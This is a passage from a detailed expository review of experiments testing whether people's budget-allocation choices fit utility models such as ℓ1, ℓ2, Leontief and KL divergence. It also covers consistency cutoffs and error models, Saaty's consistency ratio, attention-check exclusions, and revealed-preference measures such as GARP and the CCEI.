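To test sign symmetry, the researchers turned every surplus relative to a participant's ideal budget into an equal shortfall, and every shortfall into an equal surplus. For an ideal budget of 30, 30, 40, the mirror image of the pair 50, 34, 16 and 20, 25, 55 is 10, 26, 64 and 40, 35, 25. Someone who chooses 20, 25, 55 from the original pair should choose 40, 35, 25 from its mirror image. Three of the 61 participants gave matching answers in all six of their groups; coin tosses would produce about one such person. The average rate of matching was 60%, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses. ℓp distances therefore fail a basic test for most people, whose choices depend on which issue gains or loses and on whether it gains or loses.

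A person may also fail the test of issue symmetry because rotating the gaps can change their size relative to the ideals. A cut of 24 leaves 16 for an issue whose ideal is 40, but 6 for one whose ideal is 30. This difference would matter to a person with Leontief preferences even if she had no favourite ministry.

Another poll avoided this problem by using only participants whose ideal budget gave two issues equal shares. Each of its ten questions asked whether it was better to move some money from the first of these issues to the second or the same amount from the second to the first. For example, a participant whose ideal was 40, 30, 30 might choose between 40, 45, 15 and 40, 15, 45. Any formula that uses only the ideal budget and treats issues alike, including ℓ1, Leontief and the KL divergence, rates these two budgets equally, so people who followed it would have to choose arbitrarily.

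Many people consistently favoured one issue rather than choosing arbitrarily. With national ministries, 13 of 31 participants favoured the same issue in all ten questions, and three more did so in nine. With municipal issues, 20 of 31 did so in all ten questions, and six more in nine. If people chose by coin toss, only about 2% would favour the same issue in at least nine questions. The answers don't show how strong these preferences are, since a slight preference for schools over cultural events would lead to the same ten choices as a strong one.

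This result is a problem for inferring a person's ranking of budgets from her ideal budget. Two residents may both want 30 for education and 30 for health, but one may worry more about a shortfall in education and the other about a shortfall in health. No utility model can fit both of them, because it must give everyone with the same ideal the same ranking. A model could treat the two shortfalls differently only by giving extra weight to a particular ministry by name, and that ministry would have to be the same for all residents with that ideal.

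### Why weights do not repair the distances

A natural response is to weight the issues differently in the distance, so that a gap in defence might count twice as much as a gap in culture. The loss from a budget is then the sum over all issues of aⱼ|qⱼ − pⱼ|ʳ, where aⱼ is the weight of issue j and the power r determines how quickly the loss grows with the gap. Amster and colleagues tested this by asking participants to rank three budgets. In each budget, a different issue gained 2x and the other two lost x each. They repeated the question with another value of x, and then with one issue losing 2x and the other two gaining x each.

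If issue 1 has the large gap, the loss is

xʳ × [(2ʳ − 1)a₁ + (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)],

whether that gap is a surplus or a shortfall. Moving the large gap to another issue changes only the first term in the brackets. A person who follows the formula therefore puts the budget with the large gap on her most heavily weighted issue last, and she gives the same ranking in all four questions.

Suppose the ideal is 40 for defence, 30 for education and 30 for health, the weights are 2, 1 and 1, and r is 1. With x = 6, the losses are:

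| Budget | Large gap | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 52, 24, 24 | defence +12 | 36 |
| 34, 42, 24 | education +12 | 30 |
| 34, 24, 42 | health +12 | 30 |
| 28, 36, 36 | defence −12 | 36 |
| 46, 18, 36 | education −12 | 30 |
| 46, 36, 18 | health −12 | 30 |

Suppose defence matters most to someone in the ordinary sense that she wants it to get any unplanned increase and to be spared any unplanned cut. She ranks 52, 24, 24 first among the increases and 28, 36, 36 last among the cuts. No choice of weights produces both rankings, because a heavy weight on defence makes an increase as bad as an equal cut, and a light weight makes both mild. Only 12 of 65 participants gave the same ranking in all four questions.

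Another option is to use one weight for increases and another for cuts, with no difference between issues. To test this, Amster and colleagues had participants choose between a large cut to one issue with small increases to the other two, and a large increase to that issue with small cuts to the other two. For an ideal budget of 60, 30, 10, one such pair is 56, 32, 12 and 64, 28, 8. The twelve questions covered each of the three issues at four sizes of change. Someone who follows the formula with a power other than 1 should either always prefer the large cut or always prefer the large increase, but none of the 65 participants did.

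If the power is 1, the formula makes no prediction here. Because the total is fixed, the increases always add up to the same amount as the cuts, which is 4 in both budgets of the example. Both budgets therefore have the same loss whatever the two weights are, so the poll cannot be evidence against this version. But this version is of little use, because it ranks budgets the same way ℓ1 does.

A model with more flexible weights fits somewhat better. If each issue has separate weights for increases and cuts, a person may prefer a large increase for defence and a large cut for education, but her answer for any one issue should be the same at all four sizes. In the first version of the study, 11 of 33 participants met this condition for all three issues, which someone answering by coin toss would do about once in 500 cases. Another seven met it except for one answer. Adding separate exponents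 for increases and cuts would also allow a preference to change as the amounts grow, and about two thirds of participants switched preference at most once for each issue.

Most of the 11 consistent participants preferred a large increase for defence to a large cut, and nearly all preferred a large cut for education to a large increase. In the municipal version, most consistent participants favoured increases for education and cuts for cultural events. The weight people place on education seems to depend on what else is in the budget, so a designer could not measure that weight once and use it in every budget.

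The flexible formula has six weights for three issues, and none of them can be inferred from a person's ideal budget. To use it, a city would need to ask each resident many more questions, which would remove the main practical advantage of utility models.

### Counting satisfied issues

Perhaps people only check whether each issue has enough, instead of measuring gaps. In *Satisfactory Budget Division*, Gourvès, Lampis and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which a person is satisfied if a certain number of projects or more each receive at least the amount she requested. In their example, the staff of a library divide its budget among books, DVDs and records, and Alice requests 50, 50 and 0. If two satisfied requests are enough, she is content with 30, 60 and 10. Books get much less than she wanted, but DVDs get enough, as do records, for which she requested nothing.

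In this model a person is either satisfied or not. Amster and colleagues considered a related utility function, the number of issues that receive at least their ideal amount. In the poll that compared large cuts with large increases, one large cut leaves two of the three issues above their ideal, while one large increase leaves only one above it. A person who counts satisfied issues should therefore choose the large cut in all twelve questions. For example, if their ideal is 60, 30, 10, they should choose 56, 32, 12 over 64, 28, 8.

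No participant chose the large cut in more than nine of the twelve, and on average participants chose it about half the time. This is strong evidence against the view that people generally judge budgets by counting. It is weaker evidence against the original model, which makes the same prediction only if a person needs exactly two satisfied issues. Both budgets satisfy a person who needs one, and neither satisfies a person who needs three.

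Another difference is that Gourvès and colleagues treat a request as the extra money needed to bring a project up to an acceptable state, so a small request may mean that the project is already in good condition. The poll participants divided a whole budget, so a small share could equally mean that they thought the issue unimportant.

### Budgets for two years

All distances share one further property, the triangle inequality: going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For changes to a budget, it means that the size of a combined change is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts:

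‖d₁ + d₂‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖.

A choice between two single budgets cannot test this because it does not involve adding distances, so Amster and colleagues asked about budgets for two consecutive years.

The first test was whether people try to balance one year's budget against the other's. A participant whose ideal was 50, 30, 20 might learn that one year's budget would be 40, 25, 35. For the other year, she could then choose either her ideal or 60, 35, 5, which would make the two-year average equal to her ideal. In a poll of 39 people, 86% of the choices were for the ideal. When people could decide which year would have their ideal budget and which a random one, they put the ideal first 85% of the time.

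The test of the triangle inequality used only people who did not balance the years in this way. They chose between having their ideal in one year and the whole deviation in the other, or having part of the deviation in each year. For an ideal of 30, 30, 40, the options might be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation in one year | 30, 30, 40 | 10, 40, 50 |
| Deviation in both years | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 30, 50 |

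If a person adds up the distances for the two years, the triangle inequality implies that having the whole deviation in one year is at least as good as splitting it across both. Under ℓ1 distance, the two options tie, since the gaps add up to 40 either way. Under straight-line distance, the totals are about 24.5 for one year and 28.3 for both, so she should prefer to have the deviation in one year.

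In Amster and colleagues' study, 17 of 88 participants gave the same answer to at least eleven of the twelve questions. The paper counts all 17 as satisfying the triangle inequality, but only four consistently concentrated the deviation from their ideal budget in one year, as the inequality would favour. The other thirteen consistently spread it over both years. Across all participants, 63% of choices were for spreading. Impatience cannot explain this, because the concentrated option had the ideal budget in the first year, when most people wanted it. In the municipal version, choices were almost evenly divided.

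These answers are evidence against adding up distances over time, but people may still judge a single year's budget by its distance from their ideal. Squared straight-line distance ranks the budgets for any one year exactly as straight-line distance does. But over two years the squared distances add up to 600 for the concentrated deviation and 400 for the spread one, so a person who uses them prefers to spread the deviation. Her choices between budgets for the same year could not reveal that she considers one large departure from her ideal worse than two half as large.

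## Agreement thresholds and random error

Someone who follows a utility model may still misread a question or click the wrong budget. A test that requires a perfect record therefore fails some people whom the model describes well, but a lenient test passes people who answer at random. Amster and colleagues usually count people as consistent if at least 90% of their answers match, which allows one mismatch in ten questions. They call this cutoff descriptive, not statistically validated.

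The cutoff matters most in the four-issue polls that compare utility models. Each of these ten polls tested two of five models: ℓ1, ℓ2, Leontief, the KL divergence, and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the actual and ideal budgets. The two models predicted different choices in every question, so each answer matched exactly one of them.

### How many people pass at each cutoff

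The ten polls produced 708 observations. The table shows how many people matched the same model at each cutoff, and how many would match if they answered by coin toss or if they followed one of the models but made mistakes on 10% of questions.

| Answers matching one model | Observed | Coin tosses | Followers who slip on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 296 (41.8%) | 0.2% | 35% |
| 9 or more | 377 (53.2%) | 2.1% | 74% |
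| 8 or more | 466 (65.8%) | 10.9% | 93% |
| 7 or more | 557 (78.7%) | 34.4% | 99% |
| 6 or more | 649 (91.7%) | 75.4% | over 99% |

(The study's text says that allowing one mismatch adds 71 people, but the counts in its table add up to 81.)

Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Two of these match a single model on all ten questions and another 20 do so on exactly nine, so someone answering by coin toss would match a single model on at least nine questions with probability 22/1,024. Chance rates are half as large when only one direction counts as a pass, as in the test of star-shapedness.

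Most people follow neither of the two models in the poll if the cutoff is ten matching answers, but most follow one of them if it is nine. Neither cutoff is clearly wrong. Requiring ten rejects about two thirds of people who follow a model but slip on 10% of questions, and requiring nine still rejects about a quarter of them. A cutoff of seven would keep almost all of them, but would also pass a third of people who answer by tossing a coin.

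Some conclusions hold at every cutoff, including that ℓ1 poorly describes the participants in the poll that compared it with ℓ2. Two of the 64 participants matched ℓ1 on all ten questions. Only seven matched it on six or more, compared with about 24 expected if everyone had answered by coin toss.

Results also varied widely between the pooled polls. The share of people whose ten answers all matched the same model ranged from 14 of 68 when the models were ℓ1 and the KL divergence to 39 of 64 when they were ℓ2 and cosine similarity. Even ten matching answers show only that one model fits a person's answers better than its rival on these ten pairs. The person may be following a third formula that agrees with that model on those pairs.

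### Slips and near ties

Under one account of error, a person has the same small chance of making a mistake on every question, however different the options are. If everyone followed one of the two models and had a 10% chance of a mistake on each question, more people would have exactly nine matching answers (39%) than ten (35%). In the polls, 296 people had ten matching answers and 81 had exactly nine.

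If followers of a model slip on each answer with probability e, the expected ratio of people with nine matching answers to people with ten is 10e/(1 − e). The observed ratio of 81/296 gives a slip rate of about 2.7%, close to the one answer in forty that the small number of cycles implied. At that rate, about 390 of the 708 people would be followers of one of the models, and only about ten of them would have exactly eight matching answers. But 89 people had eight, which means that slips at this rate explain few of the people just below the cutoff. The rest either slip much more often or have preferences that neither model captures.

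This calculation assumes that slips on different questions are independent, which is doubtful. In the poll comparing ℓ2 with cosine similarity, 39 people had ten matching answers and nobody had exactly nine, although at a slip rate of 2.7% about eleven people should have had nine. The ten questions may have been too alike, since the algorithm does not require the pairs it picks to differ from one another and a participant may face almost the same choice several times. Ten matching answers would then be weaker evidence than a chance rate of 0.2% suggests.

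The other account is that people make more mistakes as the options get closer, until they are in effect choosing at random. Results with different numbers of issues provide some evidence for this. With three issues, none of 31 people had ten matching answers when ℓ1 was compared with ℓ2, but 24 of 64 did with four issues and 11 of 31 did with five.

In the first version of the study, Amster and colleagues attributed such contrasts to how far apart the options were. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how strongly the two models disagreed about it. The average score was below 0.1 with three issues, about 0.14 with four and about 0.17 with five. They concluded that many three-issue pairs looked nearly identical to participants. A constant slip rate would not produce this pattern. But the attention checks removed more people as the number of issues grew, so the participants who remained may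 also have been more careful.

### Allowing for close options

Amster and colleagues then tested how many inconsistencies could be explained by near ties. They excused an answer that contradicted a model if the model's distances for the two options were within a given percentage of each other, and counted how many more people this made fully consistent.

| Relative difference allowed | Newly consistent | Total consistent |
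|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 296 |
| 5% | 3 | 299 |
| 10% | 3 | 302 |
| 15% | 20 | 322 |

With an allowance of 15%, 386 of the 708 people (54.5%) were still not fully consistent with either model. The abstract reports a substantial gain for some models, especially ℓ2, with an allowance of up to 20%, but the detailed results stop at 15% and show a gain of only 26 people.

There was little room for a larger gain, because the algorithm had chosen pairs that both models rated as clearly different. The analysis does show that most contrary answers came from pairs that the model did not rate as nearly tied. Those pairs may still have been nearly tied for the participant, if she was judging the budgets by something else.

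The analysis also requires perfect consistency on the pairs it does not excuse, so one careless slip on a clear pair is enough to fail. We can combine the two allowances by counting everyone who either has nine matching answers or becomes consistent at 15%. Between 305 and 331 people, or 43% to 47%, meet neither condition.

A more basic problem is that the measure depends on how a model is written. Suppose a person's ideal gives 25 to each of four issues, and she chooses 45, 25, 5, 25 over 45, 20, 10, 25. Under ℓ2, the distances from her ideal are 28.3 for the budget she chose and 25.5 for the other. They differ by about 10%, so with an allowance of 15% her answer doesn't count against the model. Squaring the distances changes none of the choices ℓ2 predicts, but they become 800 and 650, which differ by about 20%, so the same answer now counts against the model.

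This makes it hard to compare models by how many people become consistent under the allowance. Of the 26 people who did, 14 became consistent with ℓ2 and none with the KL divergence. But for small departures from the ideal, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the gaps, so a 15% allowance is stricter under it than under ℓ2. If the researchers had squared ℓ2, fewer people would probably have become consistent with it too.

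### Saaty's consistency ratio

Economists use conventional cutoffs for the CCEI, a score of how nearly purchases fit a utility function. Researchers in other fields also rely on conventional cutoffs, and one of the best known comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a method for setting priorities that Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977. A person compares every pair of items and says how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. If she says that defence is twice as important as education, and education three times as important as health, then to be perfectly consistent, she must say that defence is six times as important as health.

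Hardly anyone meets this standard exactly. With four items, only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible sets of answers on Saaty's scale are perfectly consistent (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026, *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*). An inconsistency score therefore needs a cutoff to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, as *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) explains.

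Saaty arranged the answers about n items in a square table and calculated its largest eigenvalue, λ. This number equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. His consistency index and consistency ratio are

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1) and CR = CI/RI,

where RI is the average index of randomly filled tables of the same size, which is 0.58 for three items and 1.12 for five. He recommended accepting answers with a ratio of at most 0.1. This means, as Brunelli (2015), in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, puts it, accepting those with less than 10% of the inconsistency of a random table.

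With three items, λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of r, and r is the ratio that the first two answers imply divided by the ratio that the person states. In the example, the implied ratio of defence to health is 6. If she says 3, the consistency ratio is 0.05 and her answers pass, but if she says 2, it is 0.12 and they fail.

Her failing answers still rank defence above education and education above health, so they contain no cycle. But someone who rates A as 1.3 times as important as B, B as 1.3 times C, and C as 1.3 times A passes with a ratio of 0.06, although these answers form a cycle. Saaty's ratio measures whether the stated strengths of preference multiply correctly, so a cycle can pass if the strengths are small, and a direct check for cycles is still needed.

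Obata and Shiraishi point out that Saaty's original cutoff of 0.1 had no theoretical basis. Saaty first applied it to the index and then to the ratio, which he introduced to adjust for the number of items. They argue that even with this adjustment, it is unclear whether 0.1 represents the same degree of consistency for tables of different sizes. To address this, they propose an index whose value for a set of items equals the average of its values when each item in turn is left out.

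The 90% cutoff in the budget polls has a similar weakness. In a ten-question poll, it requires nine matching answers, which someone answering at random by coin toss would give for a given property about 1% of the time. In a twelve-question poll, it requires eleven, which would happen by chance only 0.3% of the time. Reporting the chance rate next to each result would make the polls easier to compare.

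Users of Saaty's method ask people whose consistency ratio is too high to revise their answers. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri, in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, used an experiment on judging ratios to separate random error from systematic distortion in how people turn ratios into numbers. A person who always understates large ratios might say 4 when her other answers imply 6, and would say 4 again if asked again. Most of the inconsistency came from such distortion. Asking people to revise would then change how they express their judgements as well as remove noise.

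### Who drops out before the analysis

The pass rates in the budget polls also depend on whom the researchers excluded. They removed 1,923 observations for failed attention checks, including 43% of those with four issues. If the 43% rate held in the ten polls that compared models, the pass rate among all participants would be 30% instead of 53% if none of those excluded would have reached nine matching answers, and 74% if all of them would have.

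Some careless participants must also have passed the checks by luck. About 45% of the people who failed, or some 865, rejected their own ideal budget when the poll offered it. If they were all clicking at random, a similar number of random clickers would have chosen their ideal budget by chance. About half of those would also have passed the other check if it had two options, leaving roughly 430 random clickers among the 3,239 retained observations, or 13%. If random clickers made up the same share of the 708, they would account for only about two of the 377 people who reached nine. Excluding all the random clickers would then raise the pass rate from 53% to about 61%.

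Health economists have long disagreed about whether to remove people who fail such checks from discrete choice experiments, which are surveys where people repeatedly choose between described options, such as two treatments. Researchers had deleted the answers of people who chose an option that was worse in some respect and better in none, or who always decided by a single feature. In *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) argued that this may be inappropriate because some answers labelled irrational are not. Deletion can remove valid preferences, leave an unrepresentative sample and reduce statistical power. They added that models with a random element may be able to accommodate these answers.

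Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal (2006) reached a similar conclusion on statistical grounds in *Testing Preference Axioms in Discrete Choice experiments*. They argued that if many comparisons are hard, many people with perfectly orderly preferences will contradict themselves at least once. They saw no reason to delete answers as long as the number of violations is within the range expected under a suitable model of error.

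Studies still differ in whether they exclude people who choose an option that is no better on any feature. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults* excluded 19.8% of its sample for this reason, and *Community residents' preferences for chronic disease management in Primary Care Facilities* also excluded people who failed a test of this kind. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of each group of students chose the worse option, but the researchers kept them because their answers might reflect legitimate ways of deciding. In *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, just over 78% of participants passed such tests in the practice questions, so a strict rule could remove about a fifth of the sample.

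The tests themselves are also unreliable. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, reviewed recent experiments and identified the two most common checks: a question with one clearly better option and a question that appears twice. They then built both checks into four new experiments. In all but one scenario, both were considerably worse at detecting bad response patterns than a test based on root likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a fitted statistical model gives to a person's choices. That test needs no extra questions. With two options per question, a root likelihood near one half means that the model predicts the person's answers about as well as a coin toss would.

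The attention check in the budget polls that offers the participant's own ideal budget has one clearly better option. This check is better justified than those in most health surveys, because the participant has just named that option as the best. But a participant who fails may have entered her ideal hastily and changed her mind when she saw the alternative. Excluding her removes someone without a settled ideal budget, and every utility model in the study assumes that people have one. The exclusions therefore probably make the models look more successful than they would be among all citizens. People who fail also cannot take later polls, so the selection affects those polls too.

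Analysing the data with and without the people who failed a test shows how much excluding them matters. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a survey of 161 people in Australia, reports that 91% chose the clearly better option in one test and 77% gave the same answer to a question that appeared twice. Leaving out those who failed the first test made no difference to the estimates. Leaving out those who failed the second did not change the relative importance of the features, and the researchers kept everyone.

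Researchers can also investigate why people answered as they did. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, examined apparent violations of utility theory by asking people to think aloud as they completed a choice experiment. Amster and colleagues suggest asking participants in future budget polls why they preferred one option to the other, although such answers would be hard to analyse automatically.

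### What repeated questions would add

Suppose eight of a person's ten answers match ℓ2. She may have made two mistakes, or she may prefer the two budgets that ℓ2 ranks lower. If the poll asked all ten questions again, a person who makes mistakes on 10% of questions would rarely repeat both answers that disagree with ℓ2, whereas a person with different preferences usually would. The budget polls did not systematically repeat questions, so the table of cutoffs cannot distinguish mistakes from different preferences.

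Researchers can also estimate the slip rate without relying on any utility model by asking the same question twice. If a person has a fixed preference and slips with probability e, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In the Australian survey, 23% of people changed their answer, which would imply a slip rate of about 13% if everyone slipped equally often. At that rate, only about 61% of people who truly followed a utility model would pass a 90% cutoff in a poll of ten questions. The budget polls may have a different slip rate, but researchers could measure it by repeating a few questions.

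Hougaard and colleagues show that asking a question only twice leaves several possible explanations for a changed answer. The person may have made a slip, learned something between the two questions, or changed her preference. Asking more than twice can show whether her answers become consistent. But even many repetitions cannot distinguish a person who finds two budgets equally good from one who has no settled view about them, because both would choose each budget about half the time.

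Hougaard and colleagues also propose a test of transitivity that allows for error. The researcher asks about each pair of budgets many times, keeps only the pairs where the person chose one option significantly more than half the time, and looks for cycles among them. The test sets a stricter significance level when there are more pairs, to avoid finding cycles by chance. With five budgets there are ten pairs, so an overall level of 5% becomes 0.5% for each pair. Even someone who always gave the same answer would have to judge each pair nine times to reach that level, which makes 90 questions. Hougaard and colleagues doubt that most realistic surveys could reject transitivity for an individual.

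### Fitting a model of error

A probabilistic choice model needs fewer repetitions because it uses all the answers together. It gives the probability of each choice, and can include both kinds of error:

P(A over B) = e + (1 − 2e)/(1 + exp(−k[u(A) − u(B)])).

u is the utility model, e is the rate of careless slips and k measures how sensitive the person is to differences in utility. If A and B have equal utility, the probability of choosing A is one half. As A becomes much better than B, that probability approaches 1 − e. Without careless slips, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Hougaard and colleagues derive by adding a random amount to the utility of each option and assuming the person picks the option with the larger total.

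With such a model, researchers would not need to choose a cutoff. They could calculate how probable a person's ten answers are under ℓ1, ℓ2 and the other models, and compare the results. The 90% cutoff counts all contrary answers equally, but in this comparison a contrary answer would count heavily against a model if the options scored very differently under it, and only slightly if they scored almost the same.

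A person's mistakes could then show whether ℓ2 or its square describes her better. Suppose one pair of budgets is at distances of 5 and 8 from her ideal, and another pair is at distances of 25 and 28. The difference is 3 in both pairs, so ℓ2 predicts the same error rate for both. The squared distances differ by 39 in the first pair and 159 in the second, so the squared version predicts fewer errors in the second pair.

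Ten answers are too few to estimate e and k for one person and also choose between five utility models. Researchers would have to ask each person more questions, or assume that everyone has the same slip rate and sensitivity. Some estimates would still be ambiguous, because a person who answers almost at random may be insensitive to differences in utility or may see little difference between the options. Hougaard and colleagues note that the model gives no way to distinguish these two cases. The results would also depend on the formula for errors, just as the present results depend on the cutoff, but researchers could check the formula against answers to repeated questions.

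## Consistency when people choose from budget lines

Each question in the budget polls compares only two allocations. Economists usually test for a utility function by letting a person pick any point on a budget line, many times, at changing prices. A budget line is all the combinations of goods that cost exactly what she has to spend. Each pick is more informative than a choice between two allocations, because she passed over every other combination she could have afforded.

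Suppose a person has 100 to spend on two goods that cost 1 and 2 a unit. She could buy 100 units of the first, 50 of the second, or a bundle such as (40, 30). If she takes (40, 30), economists infer that she likes it at least as much as every other bundle on the budget line and more than every cheaper bundle. The second inference assumes that more of a good is always better, so she could have improved on any cheaper bundle by spending the money left over.

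### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Write pᵢ for the prices in round i, xᵢ for the bundle she chose, and pᵢ·xⱼ for what the bundle from round j would have cost in round i. If pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, she could have afforded xⱼ when she chose xᵢ, so xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ. If a chain of such comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that

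if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xᵢ ≥ pⱼ·xⱼ.

In other words, xᵢ must not have been the cheaper of the two when she chose xⱼ. These two choices violate GARP:

| | Prices | Bundle chosen | Cost | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1, 2 | (20, 40) | 100 | 80 |
| Round 2 | 2, 1 | (40, 20) | 100 | 80 |

In each round, she could have bought the other bundle and had 20 left over. An increasing utility function that fitted both choices would have to assign each bundle a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

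The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits it. Concave means roughly that extra units of a good add less and less. His theorem is the counterpart for budget lines of the theorem that pairwise choices fit a utility function when they contain no cycle. It works by finding a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each round, such that for every pair of rounds

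Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ).

For example, suppose she had picked (40, 30) in round 1 and (30, 40) in round 2. Each bundle would have cost 110 in the other round, so GARP holds, and the construction can give the utility function min(x + 2y, 2x + y). Every bundle she could afford in round 1 has x + 2y of at most 100, so its utility is at most 100, and (40, 30) has a utility of exactly 100. The same reasoning applies to (30, 40) in round 2.

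Most of the experiments below involve only two goods, so they test whether two choices directly contradict each other, whereas the budget polls tested for cycles of three.

### Measuring the size of a violation

A person who misses her preferred point by a hair can fail GARP, just like someone who picks blindly. Economists therefore usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which discounts small violations. For a fraction e, it counts xᵢ as directly preferred to xⱼ only if

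pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e(pᵢ·xᵢ).

The CCEI is the highest e, up to 1, below which GARP holds. In the example of a violation, the unchosen bundle cost 80 out of 100 each time. For any e above 0.80, each bundle counts as strictly better than the other. At 0.80 neither comparison is strict, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.80.

*Ever since Ellsberg* states the theorem behind the index, which is also Afriat's. Choices satisfy GARP at e exactly when some utility function rates each chosen bundle at least as high as anything the person could have bought with a fraction e of that budget. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes a low score as a sign that a person spent more than she needed to reach the utility she got. On this reading, the person in the example wasted up to a fifth of her money.

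A person can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose she picks (20, 40) in round 1 as before, but (33⅓, 33⅓) in round 2. The second bundle costs exactly 100 in both rounds, so her choice in round 1 reveals that she likes (20, 40) at least as much. In round 2, (20, 40) costs only 80, so her choice there reveals that she likes it strictly less. This violates GARP, but reducing e even slightly below 1 removes the first comparison and therefore the violation, so the CCEI is still 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out this defect and adds that the economist Federico Echenique has raised wider objections to how researchers interpret the index.

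The CCEI also depends only on a person's worst violation, so someone with one large violation can score lower than someone with dozens of small ones. Two other indices avoid this. The Houtman–Maks index counts the choices in the largest set that is consistent. The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from a violation. In the example, the trader could buy each bundle for 80 in the round when she did not choose it and sell it to her for 100 in the round when she did, earning 40 on sales of 200.

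### Cutoffs and random choosers

No theory determines how high a CCEI must be for a person to count as consistent. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 in 1991, and researchers have often followed him, though some also report results for 0.90. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed judging such results by simulating people who pick a random point on every budget line and measuring how often they violate GARP.

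Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used both ideas to study generosity. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Each token was worth one to four points, often a different number for each person, so the price of giving changed from round to round. Four sessions had eight rounds and a fifth had eleven. Only 18 students violated any of the axioms tested. Fourteen of them still had a CCEI of 1, and three scored below 0.95.

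Random choosers violated the axioms 78.1% of the time with eight rounds and 94.7% with eleven. Because real people favour simple options such as keeping everything, Andreoni and Miller also simulated people by taking each round's choice from a randomly drawn student. These simulated people violated the axioms 76.4% of the time with eight rounds and 85.7% with eleven, so the students' consistency was not just a result of popular choices being consistent with one another.

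*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reported lower scores from a much larger experiment, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one account would count for payment and that each was equally likely to be chosen. Their average CCEI was 0.881. Random choosers averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP.

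| Participants | Rounds | No violation | CCEI of at least 0.95 | CCEI of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 US economics students | 8 or 11 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 1,182 Dutch adults | 25 | 23% | 45% | 50–75% |
| 93 Berkeley students and staff | 50 | not given | 65% | not given |

(The range for the Dutch adults follows from the published percentiles. The Berkeley figure comes from an earlier laboratory experiment that Choi and colleagues use for comparison.)

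These rates depend on the number of rounds, since every extra round is another chance for a contradiction. They also depend on who is choosing. The Berkeley group did better than the Dutch adults, although it faced twice as many rounds. In the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found an average of 0.920 among people under 35 and 0.843 among those aged 65 or over. Having more goods to choose from may also make the task harder. Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment with eight goods and 20 rounds in which 30% to 50% of participants violated GARP.

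A person can make foolish choices and still get a perfect score. Someone who puts all her points in the first account every time has a CCEI of 1, because a utility function that counts only the first account fits her choices. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing the second.

To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the prices and amounts swapped between the two accounts, and recalculated the CCEI. The two choices in the example of a violation are mirror images, so a person who had made only the first would have a CCEI of 1, which would fall to 0.80 once the mirror image was added. The average in the Dutch sample fell from 0.881 to 0.733. As in the budget polls, fewer people's choices fit a utility function when it must have a particular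 property, which here is treating the two accounts equally.

### Senior officials dividing public money

Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, applied the method to public spending. They invited 1,371 Pakistani officials training for promotion to senior grades, and analysed the 929 who completed at least eight of ten rounds. Each official chose her top two of nine national priorities, such as education, health, and law and order, then divided hypothetical money between them as she thought best for the country. The computer drew a new random budget line each round. The instructions explained the changing prices as, for example, differences in efficiency between the departments in charge.

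The first two columns of figures below give the CCEI for the officials and for random choosers. The last two give a similar score for how closely choices fit the CES family of utility functions.

| | Officials, any increasing utility | Random choosers, any increasing utility | Officials, CES | Random but consistent choosers, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.801 |
| 10th percentile | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.770 | 0.660 |
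| 25th percentile | 0.993 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.746 |
| Median | 1 | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.815 |
| 75th percentile | 1 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.875 |

Between 75% and 90% of the officials therefore reached a CCEI of 0.95, and between 90% and 95% reached 0.90. But at least a quarter of random choosers also reached 0.95, and at least half reached 0.90. In the Dutch experiment, which had 25 rounds, only about 5% of random choosers scored above 0.925. The same cutoff is much easier to pass in ten rounds than in 25, and Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a weaker test.

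How much weaker is unclear, because the study's figures for random choosers conflict. Appendix B reports that with ten rounds only 33.4% of them scored above 0.90 and 6.7% were perfectly consistent, but in the main results the median random chooser scored 0.945 and at least a quarter scored 1.

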